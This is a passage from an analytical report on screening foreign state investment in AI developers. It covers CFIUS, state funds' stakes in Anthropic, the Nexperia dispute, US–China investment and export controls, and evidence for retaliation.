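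These results carry over poorly to minority stakes in AI developers. Nobody can take over Anthropic against its founders' wishes, so even without screening, its shareholders had little chance of receiving a hostile takeover premium and its managers' jobs were secure. Godsell, Lel and Miller also found no drop in foreign purchases of stakes worth less than $100 million, which is some evidence that screening for control does not deter small investors. But a state fund's stake in Anthropic can be worth billions of dollars even if it is a small percentage of the company.

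Several state funds have bought shares in Anthropic under the current law, so screening has evidently not kept them out. It may have deterred them from asking for board seats or technical briefings, and it can delay related deals, as it did with Cerebras's listing. A cap on foreign states' holdings would have a larger downside than screening because it would also turn away passive investment.

### Startups that lost their Chinese investors

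The 2018 reform is a closer comparison, because it extended CFIUS's powers to minority stakes. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes research by Fiona Paine that compared American industries subject to the new filing rules with others. Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer startups in the affected industries, and the total number of venture-funded startups there fell by 10 percent.

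The second figure is surprisingly high, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in those industries. If 39 percent of those rounds had disappeared, the total would have fallen by about 4 percent. The rest of the decline seems to have come from other investors. American firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American startups by about 29 percent relative to their investment abroad. Chinese partners had helped startups enter the Chinese market, which made those startups more attractive to other investors. New investors may also have been wary of a startup whose earlier backers had stopped investing.

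The startups that did get their first funding were less innovative on average than before. In biotechnology, companies with Chinese investors became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to others, especially the riskier ones.

A frontier developer would be less exposed to these problems. Investors already know Anthropic and can read its public accounts, so they would not see the loss of MGX as a bad sign about its technology. MGX also can't offer access to a market as large as China's. The European study is more worrying, because it found that screening had its largest effects on late-stage deals, financial investors and money from outside the OECD. Investments in developers by Gulf and Singaporean state funds fit all three descriptions. Smaller AI startups, which have fewer alternatives, would be more likely to go without the money.

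### How much state money is at stake

State funds have not published what they paid in Anthropic's funding rounds, but MGX's reported gain of $20 billion allows a rough estimate of what it invested. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued along the way, a dollar invested at the February valuation of $380 billion had become about $4.06 by the end of the first day of trading, and a dollar invested at the May valuation of $965 billion about $1.71. MGX would have had to invest about $6.5 billion in February to gain $20 billion, or $28 billion in May. It invested in both rounds and already owned some cheaper shares, so its total was probably closer to the lower figure. (A large purchase in the public offering would raise the total, because those shares had gained only 17 percent.)

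Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). MGX's money would be about 3 to 13 percent of the $222 billion total that includes the $141 billion Anthropic had raised earlier.

Other state funds have also invested, so the combined share held by state funds must be higher. The table shows how much state funds would have contributed to the $65 billion May round under three assumptions. It compares those amounts with the public offering and with the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies' planned spending totals up to $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

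| Assumed state share of the May round | Amount | Compared with the public offering | Compared with the four companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $6.5 billion | 8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 25 percent | $16.3 billion | 20 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 50 percent | $32.5 billion | 40 percent | 4.4 percent |

Even under the highest assumption, the amount is small compared with what the largest American companies spend on their own. The 25 percent case looks more realistic than the 50 percent one because more than twenty investors took part, but a few large ones could have supplied most of the money. A rule against all foreign investors would cost much more than one against foreign states. SoftBank alone put $30 billion into OpenAI this year, about a quarter the size of OpenAI's $122 billion round.

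### Who would pay to replace it

Other investors could probably have replaced the state funds in May if Anthropic had accepted a lower price. If it had cut its valuation by 10 percent, for example, it would have had to sell 7.5 percent of the company instead of 6.7 percent to raise the same $65 billion. Founders, employees and earlier investors would have given up the difference, worth about $7 billion at the May valuation, but the company would have had just as much to spend on chips.

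The November offering shows that public investors could supply more money than the whole May round, at a much higher valuation. It is weaker evidence that domestic investors alone could do so, because foreigners, including MGX, also bought shares. It also took place when investors were eager. After a market crash, a state fund may be one of the few investors still willing to invest a large sum, and a developer that needs cash could then have to offer other investors a discount of far more than 10 percent to replace it.

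If nobody replaced the money, construction might slow. At the price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, $16.3 billion would pay for roughly half a gigawatt of capacity. But Anthropic still had about eight times that much in October, so losing the $16.3 billion in May would not have forced the company to stop building this year. The loss would matter more later, when its much larger computing commitments come due.

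The effect of barring state funds from data centers depends on how much computing capacity their money adds. Most of what MGX and its partners paid for Aligned went to the previous owners for an existing business. The $5 billion they committed to expansion is a better measure of what their money adds, although the sellers may also put some of their proceeds into new data centers.

A cap on state funds would also affect competition between developers, because it would raise costs mainly for the independent ones and barely affect their richest rivals. Google and Meta can pay for their models out of advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on outside investors. Supporters of exclusion should weigh this harm to competition, especially since Moran's test for denial depends on having several independent suppliers.

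### Qualcomm's use of CFIUS

Companies can also use screening against buyers they dislike for commercial reasons. In November 2017 Broadcom, a chipmaker based in Singapore but run largely from California, made an unwelcome offer for Qualcomm, and it later nominated its own candidates for Qualcomm's board. In January 2018 Qualcomm secretly asked CFIUS to review the bid, although the companies had not agreed on a deal. CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the shareholder vote on the board two days before it was due, and President Trump blocked the takeover a week later.

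In a letter to the companies' lawyers, the Treasury said it feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile networks. That security concern was plausible, but it had little to do with Broadcom being based in Singapore, since an American buyer could have made the same cuts without a CFIUS review.

The president's order blocking Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm denied Qualcomm's shareholders the chance to decide on the offer. Broadcom had offered $79 a share, and the stock closed at about $60 the day after the order, a gap of roughly $28 billion across all shares. Shareholders who kept their stock did not necessarily lose money, because the price passed $79 in the spring of 2019 after Qualcomm settled a dispute with Apple.

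The law professor Amy Deen Westbrook, whose argument Pandya recounts, calls this use of CFIUS "rent-seeking of a pure sort", meaning that managers use government power for their own benefit. She compares CFIUS to a "super poison pill". An ordinary poison pill makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive, and courts can review whether it serves shareholders, but they largely stay out of CFIUS decisions.

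Industries can also misuse screening. Paine and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for a national security label to keep out foreign competitors, and that outsiders struggle to detect this because the security reasons are secret. A company could also urge officials to investigate a rival's foreign investor to delay the rival's funding round. This tactic would be risky among the leading independent AI developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all have money from MGX.

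Still, protectionism does not seem to explain American screening as a whole. Adao and Kooi found that the United States regulates foreign buyers more tightly in sectors with more defense demand, and in those that rely more on inputs that contracts cannot fully secure. One would expect this of officials who worry about security. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, a working paper, reports that 92 percent of CFIUS denials concerned Chinese buyers, mostly of technology companies. These are averages, so they do not rule out protectionism in the Qualcomm decision or any other single case.

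### When lost investment is the aim

Supporters of screening can fairly object to counting every lost deal as a cost. Kateeva, a California company that developed a printer for making displays, raised $88 million in 2016 in a round led by Chinese investors, including two display manufacturers. American investors had been reluctant to fund its expansion. Over the next few years its founders and senior engineers began to leave, and some of its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Blocking the investment might have kept the technology in America, or it might have made the company run out of money sooner.

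Paine found broader signs that the 2018 reform partly worked. Before it, Chinese biotechnology startups tended to advance in step with American startups that had the same Chinese investors and worked on similar treatments. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. The cause could be less sharing of know-how, although the shared investors may also have backed similar companies at similar stages for unrelated reasons.

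Whether such gains justify the losses depends on how much harm a leak does. An economic model by Akcigit and colleagues weighs the startups that foreign money makes possible against the knowledge that leaks abroad. The model supports higher barriers to foreign corporate investors when the security cost is set at 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on what America has spent on nuclear deterrence, but lower barriers when the cost is more modest. For the United States, 2.3 percent of GDP is around $700 billion a year. Someone who thinks a leaked frontier model could do that much harm can accept a very expensive screening system, provided it reduces the chance of a leak.

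A cap on state funds would do little to slow AI development. If other investors replace the money, the cap has no effect on the pace, and if they don't, it slows the independent developers while Google, Meta and Chinese companies continue. People who want a slowdown may welcome even the loss of harmless investment, because less money could mean fewer data centers and more time for safety research, but a limit on computing power or on training itself would serve that goal more directly. Supporters of a cap also can't consistently argue both that the lost money is easy to replace and that losing it would slow AI development.

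### Data that would settle the size of the cost

Developers could publish how much each state fund paid in each round and how much money they turned away. If investors had offered Anthropic $130 billion in May for the $65 billion it wanted, it could have refused every state fund at little cost. If they had offered only $70 billion, losing even a tenth of that would have left the round short or forced the price down.

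CFIUS could count deals that companies abandon before making a formal filing. Many companies send it a draft notice first, so it could publish how many drafts never became formal notices and ask the parties why. Law firms could add anonymous figures on clients who dropped a deal or gave up a board seat after hearing about the review. The British government could do the same for its own system.

Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, researchers could directly test how much a cap on state ownership would cost its shareholders. If Congress announced a cap unexpectedly, they could compare the movement of Anthropic's shares that day with those of AI companies that have no state investors, much as Frattaroli did in France. If Anthropic's shares fell 1 percent relative to the others, the expected cost to shareholders would be $17.5 billion, based on the company's first-day value. To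 learn whether the cap also slowed construction, researchers would have to follow the developers' data center projects for several years.

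## Does screening provoke retaliation?

When foreign screening blocks a deal, the investors' government may retaliate by blocking a deal in the other direction, or by acting where it has more leverage, such as withholding a mineral that the other country's factories need. It may also adopt a similar rule for its own reasons, which looks like retaliation but would have happened anyway. Retaliation can escalate because each side sees its own measure as defense and the other's as an attack. If two governments are only copying each other, neither can stop the other by withdrawing its own measure.

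One measure can closely follow another without being retaliation. On October 16, 2026, China published a draft list of AI technologies whose export it planned to control. Six days later, the US Treasury proposed to ban American investment in most Chinese AI developers. Congress had ordered the Treasury to write that rule ten months earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was a reply. An offer to withdraw a measure in exchange for something is a better sign of retaliation, because governments usually keep the rules they wanted anyway. Retaliation is also less likely when a measure mostly burdens a country's own companies, since that is a poor way to punish anyone else.

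### Nexperia

Nexperia, the Dutch company that Britain forced to sell its Newport factory, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency supply law against it. His order let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year but left the shares with Wingtech, its Chinese parent. The ministry feared that production and know-how would leave Europe and that the chips might be unavailable in an emergency.

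Nexperia's European managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. They accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of making Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai factory he controlled. In early October the court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Wingtech rejected the accusations.

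On October 4 China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. About 70 percent of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban cut off much of the company's supply. Carmakers use these chips throughout a vehicle and need months to test a substitute. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It put the cost at about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion), which is about half of Nexperia's yearly sales.

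China began to allow exports for civilian use after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea on October 30. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, calling this a show of goodwill. China had already started to relent by then, so its truce with Washington probably mattered more than the Dutch concession.

The company stayed split after the suspension because the court's measures remained in force. The European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory in late October, and the Chinese unit looked for wafers in China. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of Nexperia's management. In May Wingtech and a subsidiary announced a claim in Guangdong that they valued at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its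 own Chinese companies for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech denies this, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Its shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to break up the company, although Wingtech says they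 proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

This was almost certainly retaliation. The Dutch had legal authority over the company's headquarters, but its packaging plant was in China, which gave China leverage. Karremans had wanted to keep chips available in Europe, but within weeks European factories were running short of them. The case is less useful for predicting the response to ordinary screening, because Karremans intervened in a business that Wingtech had owned for years, which is much harsher than refusing a new purchase. China could also respond so effectively only because the company had a large factory there, which no leading American AI developer has.

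### The 50 percent rule and rare earths

On the day of the Dutch order, the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have restricted Nexperia too. Until then, its Entity List had restricted only the companies it named, so a blacklisted company could buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. The new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least 50 percent, which included Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, had been on the list since December 2024. Papers from the Amsterdam court show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

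Nine days later China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chipmaking equipment and weapons. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would examine applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. They would generally refuse companies on China's own blacklists and subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more.

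China evidently borrowed the 50 percent test from American practice. But its officials could hardly have designed the whole system in nine days, so the Affiliates Rule probably affected the timing of the controls more than their content. The controls also applied worldwide, which suggests that Beijing wanted lasting power over the supply as well as a way to hurt Washington.

Both governments then bargained with their rules. After the October summit, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and China paused its October controls but kept its narrower rare-earth licensing rules from April 2025 in force. Both sides renewed the arrangement in November 2026, but only for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until January 10,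 2027. China's pause ends on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has separately suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).

The matching dates are good evidence that both sides treat these measures as bargaining chips. But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they left their underlying disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

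### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts American investment abroad. President Biden ordered these rules in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. They cover Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. Americans have to report some investments to the Treasury and may not make others. In December 2025 Congress put the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations to carry it out.

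| What the Chinese company develops | Since January 2025 | Under the October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A smaller model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Investor must notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
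| AI intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Investor must notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
| Other AI systems | Generally unrestricted | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on its 37 billion active parameters, its 14.8 trillion training tokens and a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, an American could have invested in the model's developer after notifying the Treasury. The proposal would make that investment illegal, along with investment in a startup with a much smaller model.

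The Treasury dropped the thresholds because no single number could keep up with the technology, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposed rule would also cover companies that Chinese citizens or entities can direct from elsewhere, probably to catch firms that move abroad as Manus did. It would add Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered and let the Treasury force investors to sell, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026). But it would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many purely financial ones, including stock purchases (ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). The public can comment until December 7, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027.

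A complete ban would deprive the United States of some information, because officials would no longer be notified of deals that had become illegal. The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment program, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Officials learn from the notifications about AI companies which American investors are funding which Chinese developers.

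### Chinese limits on foreign money and technology

China has also been restricting American investment in its technology companies. In the spring of 2026, officials told several private technology companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) named Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. Reuters later corrected its account of the Bloomberg report, which said that regulators had decided on restrictions for ByteDance but not that they had told the company. China has not published the guidance.

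China's move to limit American investment in its AI developers looks more like self-protection than retaliation. Meta's purchase of Manus prompted it, and officials wanted to keep American investors from gaining stakes in sensitive Chinese technology. It would be a weak punishment, because American law already prohibited many of these investments and Chinese developers could do without the money. In January 2026 Moonshot raised $700 million and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million, and Fortune describes rounds like these as largely funded by the Chinese state and state-backed companies.

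A Chinese regulation on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, lets the government review investments for security risks and bans companies from evading export controls by sending engineers overseas. Christopher Beddor, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, thinks the rules mainly target Chinese companies, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

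Other articles of the regulation are openly retaliatory. If a country sets up barriers to Chinese investors, Chinese officials can investigate and restrict trade with it, and can add to a sanctions list people who helped write or enforce discriminatory measures (Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation*, 2026). Chinese officials call these "necessary and defensive measures" (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment*, 2026). China's planning agency gained similar powers on December 1 but has explained only vaguely what counts as harming Chinese investors, according to Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026).

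China could use the regulation against companies as well as governments. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was among the American companies that shut Chinese investors out of their stock market listings this year, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026). SpaceX does little business in China, but Elon Musk also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. Article 25 lets officials extend countermeasures to organizations that a targeted person controls or helps run, according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*. Nobody has reported such a step against Tesla, and SpaceX listed before the regulation took effect, but executives with factories in China now have a reason to hesitate before excluding Chinese investors.

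The two countries now restrict investment in both directions:

| | American restrictions | Chinese restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| American money in Chinese AI | Outbound bans and notifications | Government approval before some developers accept it |
| Chinese money in American AI | CFIUS review, and some companies' own refusals | Security review of investments abroad |

China also uses its list of export-controlled technologies. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China revised the list for the first time since 2008 and added personalized recommendation technology. That gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included the algorithm. The timing and the choice of technology make this the clearest Chinese response to an American screening decision. It was also effective, since ByteDance reportedly kept the technology.

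China's October 2026 draft would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026), it would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents for settings such as defense, and might restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Some digital services would fall outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft looks more like America's short-lived controls on model weights than retaliation for any one decision.

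Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate against China's draft export controls, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). But three weeks later, Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China extended its own pause on November 9, although the US Treasury had just proposed the investment ban. Each government seems able to tolerate a new restriction while it wants something else from the other, but neither can take much reassurance from a two-month truce.

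### Would shared ownership make either side more careful?

If American investors owned part of Moonshot and Chinese investors owned part of OpenAI, both countries would lose money from a conflict that ruined either company. The investors would also learn something about how the companies were run, which might correct exaggerated fears. Separate ownership removes these ties, and officials who know little about a rival country's developers may assume the worst and press their own developers to move faster, with less time for safety testing.

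But economic ties have often failed to restrain governments. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's most important trading partners. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have argued that governments can use these ties as weapons, because a government that controls a crucial point in a network can cut others off or spy on them. Nexperia is a good example, since most of the chips it made in Europe went to China for packaging before they reached customers.

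Minority stakes are a particularly weak restraint. A government that thinks military superiority is at risk will not change course to protect a pension fund's 2 percent stake in a foreign developer. The other side could freeze the shares but would gain little other leverage from them. The loss of information is more serious, but governments can exchange information directly. Washington and Beijing agreed to start talks on AI after Xi's visit to the United States this fall, while both were still tightening their investment rules.

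A cap on all foreign states' stakes in AI developers would also restrict friendly governments, which might retaliate. The best precedent is mild. In March 2006, days after Dubai Ports World agreed to give up its American terminals, the United States and the Emirates postponed a round of free trade talks, and they never completed the agreement. The Emirates remained a military partner and kept buying American aircraft. Today they could do more harm by delaying the Abu Dhabi data center campus or withdrawing some of their promised investment. But a cap that also covered Norway and Singapore would be harder for China to condemn as discrimination, the ground on which its new regulation allows countermeasures.

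### Interventions that drew no visible response

Famous disputes make retaliation seem more common than it is, because blocked deals that had no consequences get little coverage. Beijing did not publicly link any trade measure to the forced sales of Grindr and the Newport factory or to the closure of MineOne's Wyoming site. Japan's government objected when President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel but took no action against American companies. Washington also appears not to have retaliated for China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus.

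In November 2022, Canada ordered three Chinese companies to sell their stakes in Canadian lithium miners. China protested but imposed no visible penalty. When Canada put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminum in 2024, however, China retaliated within months with tariffs on Canadian farm products. The Canadian tariffs hurt far more Chinese companies than the order to sell three small mining stakes, so China had more reason to respond.

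Retaliation can be hard to identify, though. In 2018 Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China's competition regulator had not approved it in time. China denied any link to its trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders can't prove one. Blocked investments can also add to other grievances. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Australia gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, which included Australia's rejection of more than ten Chinese investments. By then China had restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine. Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 was the more obvious trigger for those restrictions, but the blocked investments may have contributed.

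### Counting interventions and responses

Researchers could start with every deal that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the larger EU countries have blocked or unwound since 2016, whether or not it made news. For each deal, they would record any measure the investor's government took against the screening country over the next 90 days, and over the next two years to catch slower responses. They would also need a baseline rate for such measures, since governments in a trade war often adopt new ones anyway.

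Suppose countermeasures followed 12 of 100 interventions within 90 days, and also followed 8 percent of randomly chosen dates within 90 days. Chance alone would then produce 12 or more about one time in ten, so the result would be only weak evidence that screening provokes retaliation. If countermeasures followed 40 of the 100 interventions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Studies of retaliation should separate refusals of new purchases from seizures of control like the Dutch one, and compare companies that depend on factories in the investor's country with companies that don't. Detecting quiet retaliation would require other records, such as how long Chinese regulators take to approve mergers or export licenses for companies from each country before and after an intervention. For the most important rules, drafting dates would help show whether officials were retaliating or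 carrying out an existing plan. Few governments publish those dates, but the talks over the January truce may provide other evidence. If Beijing offers to drop its limits on American investment in Chinese AI in exchange for changes to the Treasury's rule, those limits are at least partly a bargaining chip. If it refuses to discuss them, it probably wanted the limits regardless of the Treasury's rule.
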